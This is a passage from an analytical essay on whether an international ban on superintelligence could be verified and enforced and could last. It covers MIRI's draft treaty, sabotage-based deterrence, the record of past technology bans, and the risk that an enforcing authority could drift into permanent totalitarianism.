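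A ban could leave existing chips in place or require countries to dismantle them. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving them in place shortens the breakout time, the time a country needs to build the forbidden system once it decides to. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. However, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that under an agreement based on verification, the other side can respond to a detected breakout at once by leaving the agreement too. Cheating first then brings little advantage. That may deter a government that wants to win, but if deterrence fails, the result is the race that the ban was supposed to prevent.

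### What the draft treaty threatens

Under Article X, a member that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection. Until then, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave. No member has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Members must also protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum or similar protection.

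Every challenge inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, so at first the United States or China could block any inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. If one country used its veto, both governments would still have their own intelligence services and everything the technical body collects. The veto would also look suspicious, but a country with something to hide might prefer that to an inspection.

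An accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Under Article XII, these include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes to disable or destroy AI hardware. A member may take these actions against any country, including one that never signed, if it has "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence. Under the draft, any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is presumed to be such an attempt.

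Except in emergencies, members should try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before attacking. The attacker has to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat is gone, and it may not annex territory or use the attack to bring about regime change. Other members agree not to retaliate. The council reviews each attack, but the attacker doesn't need its approval beforehand. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could also veto a finding against itself.

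The treaty has no end date. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either send its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places the council approves or disable them permanently. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties, and that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty despite the consequences.

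A government that had decided to build superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over the chips it needed. Scher and colleagues therefore mention tougher options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. Such switches would make leaving the ban much harder, but they would also give each country a way to cripple part of the other's economy in an unrelated crisis.

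### The risk of war

A threat to destroy a data center is believable against a small country. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do. Each would have to wonder whether the other would risk a nuclear war to destroy a data center, and a government that doubted it would be the most tempted to cheat.

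Matthew Barnett adds that creating a worldwide ban might mean going to war with countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues expect pressure from the United States and China, and access to AI services, to persuade nearly every country to join. In their earlier research agenda, Peter Barnett and Scher rated the risk of war as low under an internationally coordinated halt and high if countries instead restrain one another by threatening sabotage. The draft treaty relies on both cooperation and threats, so the risk of war under it depends on how often members would have to carry out the threats.

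False alarms could lead to bombing more often than anyone intends. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival runs a secret project in 5% of years, and that intelligence services detect half of those projects but raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Only about a third of their alarms would then be real, so a government that bombed after every alarm would hit innocent targets about twice as often as guilty ones.

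### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think countries will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not they sign an agreement. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centers if necessary. They expect this threat to deter countries from trying. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend clear steps of escalation, data centers far from cities and more openness about what happens inside them.

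*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects the idea of a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want many of the dangerous abilities a moratorium would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work. It argues that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". MIRI's draft treaty meets part of this objection, since it provides for both inspections and the use of force.

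MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) agrees that countries will act against rivals' AI projects, but doubts that sabotage would stop those projects. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as an example of a line nobody may cross. Drawing the line there leaves very little time to react, and a country could approach it in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Developers can also restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, sabotage slowed both sides' projects but never halted them. If attacks on AI projects only delay them, a government may feel it has to threaten something more valuable, which makes escalation more likely.

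AI Frontiers focuses mainly on how hard it is for each side to see what the other is doing. Stockpiled chips might be for a superintelligence project or for an ordinary cloud service, and a breakthrough in algorithms might leave no visible sign. A government has a reason to attack first if it expects to be attacked as soon as its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence. Spying could make matters worse, because the agents who monitor a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

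In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. That is a fair answer to anyone who imagines a world without such threats, but it is less convincing against MIRI, which wants countries to draw the line much earlier, at chip factories and large data centers. Satellites and inspectors can see those, and getting from there to superintelligence would take longer. The draft treaty takes this approach. An early line makes a mistaken attack less likely, but it also means threatening force over activities that many governments will consider harmless.

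### When one side suspects a secret project

Even leaders who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build could abandon the ban if they suspected a rival of breaking it. If the rival were building superintelligence, staying out would no longer prevent a catastrophe, and it would leave any benefits to the rival.

The simple model can show how much suspicion would lead a state to break the ban, again with D = 9V. The added assumptions are that a state loses V if a rival wins the race, that two competing states are equally likely to win, and that a second project doesn't add to the risk of catastrophe. The table ignores penalties.

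| Leader's estimate of the risk of catastrophe | Chance of a secret rival project above which breaking the ban pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | none needed |
| 12% | 19% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 89% |

If racing made both projects more reckless, as Armstrong and colleagues would predict, leaders would need to be more confident that a rival was cheating to justify joining in. Even so, those who put the risk only slightly above the break-even 10% might abandon the treaty over a moderately credible intelligence report. Those who put it at 50% would need to be nearly certain of the cheating.

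A leader with such a report could ask for an inspection, which the rival might veto, or attack the suspected site and risk a war. Scher and colleagues don't claim their safeguards would always prevent this situation. They acknowledge that leaders may weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds despite the treaty against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

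## How long have past bans on technologies lasted?

A ban on superintelligence would have no exact precedent, but people have turned away from other tempting technologies, and one or two of those decisions held for centuries. Some of the cases in the table rest on treaties, while in others a ruler, a regulator or a scientific community restricted the technology.

| What people gave up | Starting | Outcome so far |
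|---|---|---|
| China's treasure fleets | 1433 | China stopped, and European fleets took over the Indian Ocean after 1498 |
| Better firearms in Japan | early 1600s | Held for about 250 years |
| The spread of nuclear weapons | 1970 | Treaty in force, but four more states have the bomb |
| Solar geoengineering | 1974 | Little research until 2006, and still no large-scale use |
| Biological weapons | 1975 | Treaty in force, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start |
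| New nuclear reactors in the US | late 1970s | Almost none for 35 years |
| Medium-range land-based missiles | 1988 | Treaty collapsed in 2019 |
| Human cloning and gene-edited babies | 1990s | No confirmed clone, but one scientist produced edited babies |
| Chemical weapons | 1997 | Treaty in force, but Syria broke it |

### Nuclear weapons

When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, five states had tested a nuclear bomb, and many people feared that dozens would have one within a generation. *Three Strikes*, an essay from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Today there are nine, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which joined in 1985 and left 17 years later.

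In late December 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*, North Korea cut the inspectors' seals at its reactor and reprocessing plant, disrupted their surveillance equipment and ordered them out. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The monitoring worked, since other governments knew what was happening within days, but they failed to prevent North Korea's first nuclear test more than three years later, in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after the test. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that North Korea now has around 60 warheads.

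Iran may be the next country to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. SIPRI's yearbook (2026) reports that the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 ended the IAEA's continuous monitoring of Iran's nuclear facilities. In September 2026, Iranian lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the treaty. *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reports that many of them think staying in will "bring nothing but losses". By November, the head of parliament's national security committee was saying that deputies were ready to pass the bill urgently, according to *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026). MIRI's draft also allows strikes as a last resort, but in Iran they left inspectors unable to monitor whatever survived.

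### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has 190 members but no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, then violated it by running the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network disguised as a civilian drug industry. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments suspected a violation but had little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

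The US government believes that other countries have cheated since. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes a State Department finding that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme. According to the Arms Control Association, an earlier US report named six countries as possessing or pursuing such weapons. These accusations come from one government and are mostly against its rivals, and the convention provides no way to check them.

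By 2023, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. SIPRI calls the convention one of the most successful disarmament treaties. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and seemed to have given up its weapons by 2016, used chemical weapons several times from 2014 onwards. It had not declared everything to the inspectors, who are good at counting what a state does declare.

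### A treaty between two great powers

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, is probably the treaty most like MIRI's draft in its politics. It had no end date and banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 of these missiles within three years of the treaty taking effect, and each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years.

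The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted 31 years. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. American officials also disliked that the treaty did not limit China's missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Russia has since fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, most recently in May 2026.

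In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett lists the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests among the pauses that turned into indefinite bans. But the moratorium lapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and became an indefinite ban only through a treaty two years later. France and China never signed the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. Governments could restore the ban because the world survived a few dozen more explosions. They might not get that chance with a ban on superintelligence if a single lapse were enough to produce one.

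States also leave treaties when they feel threatened. Lithuania left the convention on cluster munitions in March 2025, the first time any state had withdrawn from a humanitarian arms control treaty. By early 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all left the ban on anti-personnel mines, citing the danger from Russia.

### Clones and edited babies

Researchers cloned a sheep in 1996 and announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Dozens of countries forbid human cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it, so something other than the threat of prison is holding people back, probably a mix of disgust, medical risk and lack of demand.

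Editing the genes of embryos has been harder to stop. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered with CRISPR, a cheap gene-editing tool, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. No other team has announced such a birth since, so the punishment and disgrace may have deterred people. But a small group had broken the norm within about six years of the tool's invention, and the authorities acted only after the babies were born.

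### Restraint without a ban

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. No reactor started in the United States between 1978 and 2013 was ever finished. Rick Korzekwa, who reviewed this and two other cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), attributes much of this to safety rules that raised construction costs tenfold. Reactors had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them. Once companies built fewer, they stopped learning how to cut costs, which gave utilities another reason not to order any.

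Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, faces a similar circular problem. Opponents say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments, and activists have blocked even small ones. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and cost about a thousandth of that. Climate scientists long treated the subject as taboo, but the taboo on publishing was fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years.

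### Guns in Japan, ships in China

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. After the Tokugawa family took control of Japan in 1603, their government licensed gunsmiths, concentrated production in a few towns and ordered few guns. Farmers kept large numbers to protect their crops, so the popular story that Japan gave up the gun is exaggerated. But the weapons hardly improved for 250 years. During that time Japan was at peace, admitted few foreigners and had one government strong enough to control its lords. When American warships arrived in 1853, the Japanese rearmed quickly. The longest case of restraint in the table therefore depended on an authoritarian state and the absence of outside rivals. That makes it a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants a ban without authoritarian rule and cannot remove outside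 rivals.

China's Ming dynasty sent seven large fleets across the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433, some as far as East Africa, and then stopped. Later emperors restricted seagoing ships, and shipbuilders lost the skills to build such fleets. China did not resume the voyages, but its decision did not stop the Portuguese, who reached India by sea in 1498.

### Heninger's argument

Jeffrey Heninger, who did the research behind Korzekwa's review, thinks critics of an AI ban overlook how ordinary such restraint is. In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Heninger (2023) points out that Americans built few reactors in the 45 years after 1978 because regulators kept adding rules for that one industry, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone told in 1978 how few reactors would be built might have guessed that the cause was a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian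 police state. Bertrand Russell had argued in 1961 that humanity needed a World Authority to survive nuclear weapons, but nobody created one. Heninger thinks people who expect a long AI ban to require a global police state are making the same kind of mistake.

Heninger also explains why rules in one country can stall a technology everywhere. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, where skilled people, investors and customers have gathered over many years. If regulators destroy such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear abroad, and countries that flout international norms tend not to attract inventors. Copying a technology is much easier than inventing it, because the copier knows that it works and can hire people who have built it. Heninger therefore claims that governments can prevent a technology from being invented far more easily than they can prevent it from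 spreading.

His main evidence is nuclear weapons. He counts only the United States and France as having developed them independently. Decades later, India, Pakistan and North Korea have roughly the weapons the superpowers had in the 1940s and 1950s. France's independence is debatable, since French scientists had worked on the wartime Allied project, but excluding France would only strengthen his point about copying.

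If he is right, this helps the advocates of a ban considerably, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet, while the NPT has to contain a technology that already exists, which is hard. But many of the ingredients of superintelligence have already spread, including the transformer and the downloadable models. A record like the NPT's would also not be good enough. Korzekwa points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with how much people built, so that two reactors were about twice as worrying as one. The world has survived having four more nuclear-armed states than in 1968, but by MIRI's reasoning it would not survive the first superintelligence.

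### Which cases get counted

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have profited from a technology but held back. Because it collects only these cases, it cannot show how often people hold back. By October 2023 the group had investigated three cases, the third being trials that test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. Its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* still included weapons and human genetic engineering as plausible cases that nobody there had examined.

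Many bans have failed, and a reader of Heninger's essay complained that it left them out. A church council forbade the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, and armies kept using them. American Prohibition lasted 13 years. The reader suggested that in the failed cases people could make or do the forbidden thing cheaply and without being noticed, which is not true of building a reactor. On that view, a ban on AI would resemble the successful bans only while training needs a large data center.

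The rewards were also smaller, or at least harder to collect. A country that replaced coal with nuclear power would save many lives, but a utility can't charge for cleaner air. Korzekwa thinks this is the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation, and he expects the profits from AI to be easier to capture. Heninger answered a similar objection by saying that governments did not yet believe the grand promises about AI. In a British strategy paper he checked, "AI" appeared 15 times and "nuclear" 43 times. That was a fair answer in 2023, but it is weaker now that the United States licenses even the rental of AI chips to Chinese companies.

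Most of these bans also did not restrict knowledge. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and many of its members kept making them. The test ban banned nuclear explosions in the air but allowed them underground. Chemistry students still learn how nerve agents work. Apart from American nuclear secrecy, little in the record resembles the draft treaty's limits on research. An advocate could find this somewhat encouraging, because bans on weapons that need rare materials or large factories have lasted for decades even though much of the science was public.

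Another reader thought that history was a poor guide because surveillance keeps getting cheaper. Past governments may have managed without a police state partly because they could not afford a thorough one. Heninger's cases show that regulators have used ordinary powers to stop industries. They are much weaker evidence of what governments would do with much stronger powers if the ordinary ones began to fail.

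### From fifty years to for ever

Most of the evidence for worldwide restraint covers about 50 years. To see what that is worth, suppose that a ban has the same chance p of collapsing every year. Its chance of lasting n years is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 13% | practically zero |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
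| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

A ban with a 1% risk of ending each year is more likely than not to last 50 years, so people living under it could easily take it for permanent. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in 23,000. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk has to be around 0.01%.

Past bans have not lasted long enough to show that the yearly risk of collapse is as low as 0.01%. The 1963 ban on above-ground nuclear tests, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons are all still in force, and their ages add up to about 250 years. If the yearly risk were 1.2%, there would be only a 5% chance of getting through 250 ban-years without a collapse. The record is therefore enough to show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly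 risk is below about 1.2%. At 1.2%, a ban has a 30% chance of lasting a century. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 0.01% would take nearly 30,000 ban-years without a collapse.

Even this estimate is generous, because the five treaties depend on the same great powers and could fail together, and because they exclude the INF Treaty, which collapsed after 31 years. Including it raises the ceiling to about 1.6%.

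Staying in force is also the wrong test for a ban on superintelligence, since the Biological Weapons Convention stayed in force while the Soviet Union was ignoring it. If the Soviet programme, North Korea's bomb and Syria's chemical attacks each count as a failure, the five treaties have averaged about one serious breach per treaty every 85 years. Iraq and Libya also ran secret nuclear programmes while they belonged to the NPT, and including them makes the average about one every 50 years.

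The yearly risk need not stay constant. Some institutions become harder to abolish as people get used to them. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed that if we know only that something has lasted T years, its chance of lasting at least another t years is T ÷ (T + t). By this rule, a 50-year-old ban has a 5% chance of reaching 1,000 years, which is far better than 0.004% but still poor. The rule can't be applied to a new ban, which has no track record. A ban on AI could also become more likely to fail with age if better algorithms kept lowering the cost of breaking it.

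### Persuading the next generation

Heninger accepts much of this. He thinks 50 years of evidence is useful for judging a 100-year pause and much less useful for judging a 1,000-year one. But he doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation. In his model, people first build an institution that survives for a generation and then convince the next generation that it is worth keeping. If they fail to convince the next generation, force won't save the institution, because eventually even the elite stop believing in it. He describes this as an oversimplified account of what happened to the Soviet Union.

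In this model, with a new generation every 25 years, a ban that lasts 1,000 years must pass through 40 handovers. For a 90% chance of surviving them all, each handover must succeed about 99.7% of the time. A ban that lasts a century needs only about 97%, because it passes through four. If Heninger is right that rulers who have stopped believing in a policy also stop enforcing it, the ban still has a better chance of lasting this way than by force alone.

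A successful ban on superintelligence may be hard to sustain because people who grew up under it would have no disaster to remember. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and that opponents of infecting volunteers in medical research cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left syphilis untreated in hundreds of Black men. Supporters of a superintelligence ban would instead have to convince later generations that a machine nobody had ever built would have killed everyone.

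## Could the enforcing authority turn into a permanent totalitarian state?

If later generations stopped believing in the ban, the enforcing authority could give it up or maintain it by force. Critics fear that it would choose force, and that decades of monitoring would by then have given it the means to stay in power permanently, resulting in stable totalitarianism. An ordinary dictatorship mostly wants people to stay out of politics, but a totalitarian state demands complete subservience from everyone. *Stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines such a regime as stable if it lasts for centuries or millennia. None has come close. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea for 78.

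### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

Much of the debate goes back to *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), a book chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan. He writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, though they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to keep power. He says they used the rest to try to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants of their rulers.

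Caplan asked whether past totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world had been lucky. If totalitarianism always collapses on its own, he explains in excerpts on the economics website Econlib (2005), it probably isn't a global catastrophic risk. But if those regimes ended by accident, later rulers could study their mistakes and avoid them.

Nazi Germany ended in military defeat, while the Soviet Union and China softened from within. Soviet killing fell greatly after Stalin died in 1953, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died in 1976. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan thinks a major reason was that the new leaders could see freer countries doing better. This gave them a reason to doubt their system and a model for changing it.

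To last, a totalitarian regime needs successors who still believe in it, so it should shield them from foreign ideas. But a country that isolates its future leaders falls behind its rivals. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that makes succession easier, and the great political danger is movement towards world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind.

| What ended or softened past regimes | Example | What could remove it | Under MIRI's draft treaty |
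|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat by a foreign army | Germany, 1945 | A world government | The United States and China keep their armies |
| Successors who believe less | The Soviet Union after Stalin | Life extension, lie detection, or an AI that carries on a dead ruler's policies | Forbids the most advanced AI, but not the other two |
| The example of freer countries | Eastern Europe, 1989 | A world government, or totalitarian rule in every country | Countries keep their own political systems |

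In a passage he quotes in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan also suggests that a regime might use genetic testing to protect itself instead of hunting for sceptical thoughts, since political orientation is partly genetic.

China may show that the softening can reverse. Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026) introduces an interview in which the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China is now closer to totalitarianism than authoritarianism, after a brief period in the 1980s when real political reform seemed possible. If Pei is right, a later successor can tighten a system that an earlier one relaxed. It would also mean that one of the two governments leading MIRI's council already resembles what critics fear the council might become.

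Caplan's warning applies quite directly to a ban. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), he describes a scenario in which "overblown doomsday worries become the rationale for world government". He says fascists and communists both persuaded people that a grave danger called for great sacrifices. Campaigners against superintelligence say something similar, but so did the people who wanted to fight Hitler, so the resemblance doesn't show whether the danger is real. Caplan assumes that it mostly isn't. In Utilitarian Podcast's *Bryan Caplan on open borders, UBI, totalitarianism, AI*, he treats unsafe AI as a fanciful scenario, although he says he would change his mind a lot if prediction markets gave a 10% chance of very serious AI risk. He also plays down his own scenario, and told his blog's readers that if his chapter made them fear for their future, they were taking him too seriously.

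### A single point of failure

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to want stronger global government, but he shares some of Caplan's worry. When a terrible ideology captures one country today, nearly 200 others can still try something different. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a sufficiently harmful ideology or interest group captured it, Bostrom writes, "it could be game over for political progress", because the rulers might never permit the experiments that would show a better way. He thinks a world government might also be more prone than a national one to bureaucratic paralysis and to drifting away from the public interest, because it would be further removed from its citizens.

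A superpower that could impose its will on everybody else would create the same problem without a world government. Bostrom notes that such a superpower would in theory be enough to protect a vulnerable world. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends him against the charge of ignoring the dangers, and expects he would agree that totalitarianism and surveillance pose astronomical risks.

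MIRI's council would at first need both American and Chinese consent, so a faction that took over one of the two governments couldn't use the council against the rest of the world by itself. But the veto wouldn't protect citizens from their own governments. Neither country could use the council to stop the other from abusing the ban at home, and both might become repressive at the same time.

On the podcast, Caplan points out that George Orwell's *1984* has three superstates and no world government. Each is a stagnant tyranny that has closed itself off and faces no serious prospect of change. Rivals put pressure on a tyranny only if its people can find out that life is better elsewhere or if the rivals threaten to overtake it. MIRI's draft would deliberately prevent countries from overtaking one another in the most advanced AI, though it wouldn't close any borders.

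### How an inspectorate could drift

A ban could lead to tyranny without anyone planning it if officials took a series of steps that each seemed reasonable at the time. Security agencies and arms inspectors have already taken similar steps in other fields.

Officials might start by widening the definition of forbidden research, much of which MIRI's draft leaves to them. They would have a reason to ban too much, because they would be blamed for allowing a dangerous experiment, but hardly anyone would notice if they banned a harmless one. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on exports of weapons and related technology, went too far in 2013 when they added controls on "intrusion software" to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. Security researchers complained that the wording also covered things they used every day to find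 and fix flaws. The members added exemptions in 2017, but only after researchers had spent years objecting publicly.

People can't argue in public about a decision they know nothing about, and a ban on dangerous knowledge gives officials a good reason to explain as little as possible. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that banned nuclear physics in that world couldn't explain the ban in any detail, because the explanation would help people make bombs. Under an AI ban, a researcher who thought officials had forbidden a harmless method would also struggle to argue the case in public, because outside experts would have to see the method to judge it.

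Secrecy protected one American surveillance programme for seven years. From 2006, a secret court allowed the NSA to collect phone records in bulk under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The public learned about the programme only in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. Four months earlier, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was monitoring them. Once the phone programme was public, an appeals court ruled that the law didn't authorise it, and Congress ended it in 2015.

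Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, and his successors were still renewing it more than 45 years later. An emergency law let Egypt's police hold people without trial from 1981 to 2012.

Officials would find it especially easy to prolong a ban on superintelligence, because the conditions for lifting it are so demanding. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might wait until alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, has succeeded for years and experts agree that its methods work. They also mention strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders might add solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability. These conditions are sensible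 if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI thinks, but officials who wanted to keep the enforcing authority in place could always cite one that hadn't been met.

Emergency powers sometimes end. The law that the NSA had used to collect phone records expired in March 2020 because Congress had given it an end date and did not renew it. MIRI's draft has regular reviews but no end date.

The authority would know where AI researchers worked and what the world's data centers were computing, and this information would also be useful to spies, tax inspectors and political police. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. The Security Council replaced the inspectorate that December, and the new one didn't get into Iraq until November 2002. Domestic agencies have strayed further from their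 original purposes. In 1956 the FBI began a secret programme to disrupt the American Communist Party. By the time activists broke into an FBI office in 1971 and exposed it, the programme had spread to civil rights groups, student protesters and the Ku Klux Klan.

A faction that took over the authority would inherit its files and staff. In January 1933, Hermann Göring took charge of the interior ministry of Prussia, Germany's largest state. The Prussian political police had been watching Nazis as well as Communists, and by the end of April he had turned the force into the Gestapo.

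An international inspectorate offers a faction much less power, but a strong member state can still pressure it. In 2002 the United States pushed through the dismissal of José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. American officials accused him of mismanagement, while he said they wanted to stop him from bringing Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

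Nobody has ever governed the whole world, so there is no precedent for an authority without outside rivals. In the American and international cases, journalists, courts or lawmakers usually exposed the abuse or ended it, though often late. Germans who opposed the Gestapo could rely on none of these, and it took foreign armies to destroy it 12 years later. If an enforcing authority silenced its critics and had no outside rivals, neither remedy would be available.

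These cases show that agencies can take these steps, but they provide little evidence of how often agencies do. Many inspectors with intrusive powers, such as those in American nuclear plants and slaughterhouses, have kept to their assigned duties for decades.

### Does surveillance keep regimes in power?

Some of the best evidence on AI surveillance comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. Police and other security bodies signed 28,023 of these contracts with facial-recognition companies. One municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

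Local security agencies bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, mostly in the following quarter. Showing that the technology worked is harder, because officials tend to buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely protests are but is outside police control. Weather that favoured protests led to less unrest in places whose police had already built up more facial recognition than in places whose police had less. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which makes it less likely that some general difference between the places, such as wealth, explains the result. Security agencies that had bought more facial recognition also hired fewer police afterwards and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

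The purchases strengthened the companies too. Within two years of its first politically motivated contract, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Such contracts also made a company three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control protests can therefore get a stronger industry that offers it better tools. MIRI's draft would do little to stop this, because facial-recognition models are typically far too small to reach its limits on training.

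Beraja and colleagues measured local unrest, not the regime's survival, and they don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the COVID restrictions despite the surveillance cameras. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, but it stayed in power.

East Germany is a reason to doubt that surveillance alone can save a regime. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 citizens, and well over 100,000 informants. The regime still collapsed within months of Hungary opening its border with Austria, and the Soviet army didn't step in to rescue it. This fits Caplan's account fairly well, since much of the pressure came from outside. A world authority would have no neighboring country for its citizens to flee to.

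Matthew Barnett uses East Germany to argue that a political culture can last a long time. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that former East Germans still wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans did. People who grew up under a ban might likewise keep supporting strict controls without being forced to. But the same study projected that the difference would disappear within one or two generations, and these attitudes hadn't prevented the East German regime from collapsing. The example is good evidence that political attitudes can outlast a government, but not that they can keep one in power forever.

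### The treaty authors' answer

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their treaty's provisions for centralising AI infrastructure, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. But they think the world's current course "carries far greater authoritarianism risk".

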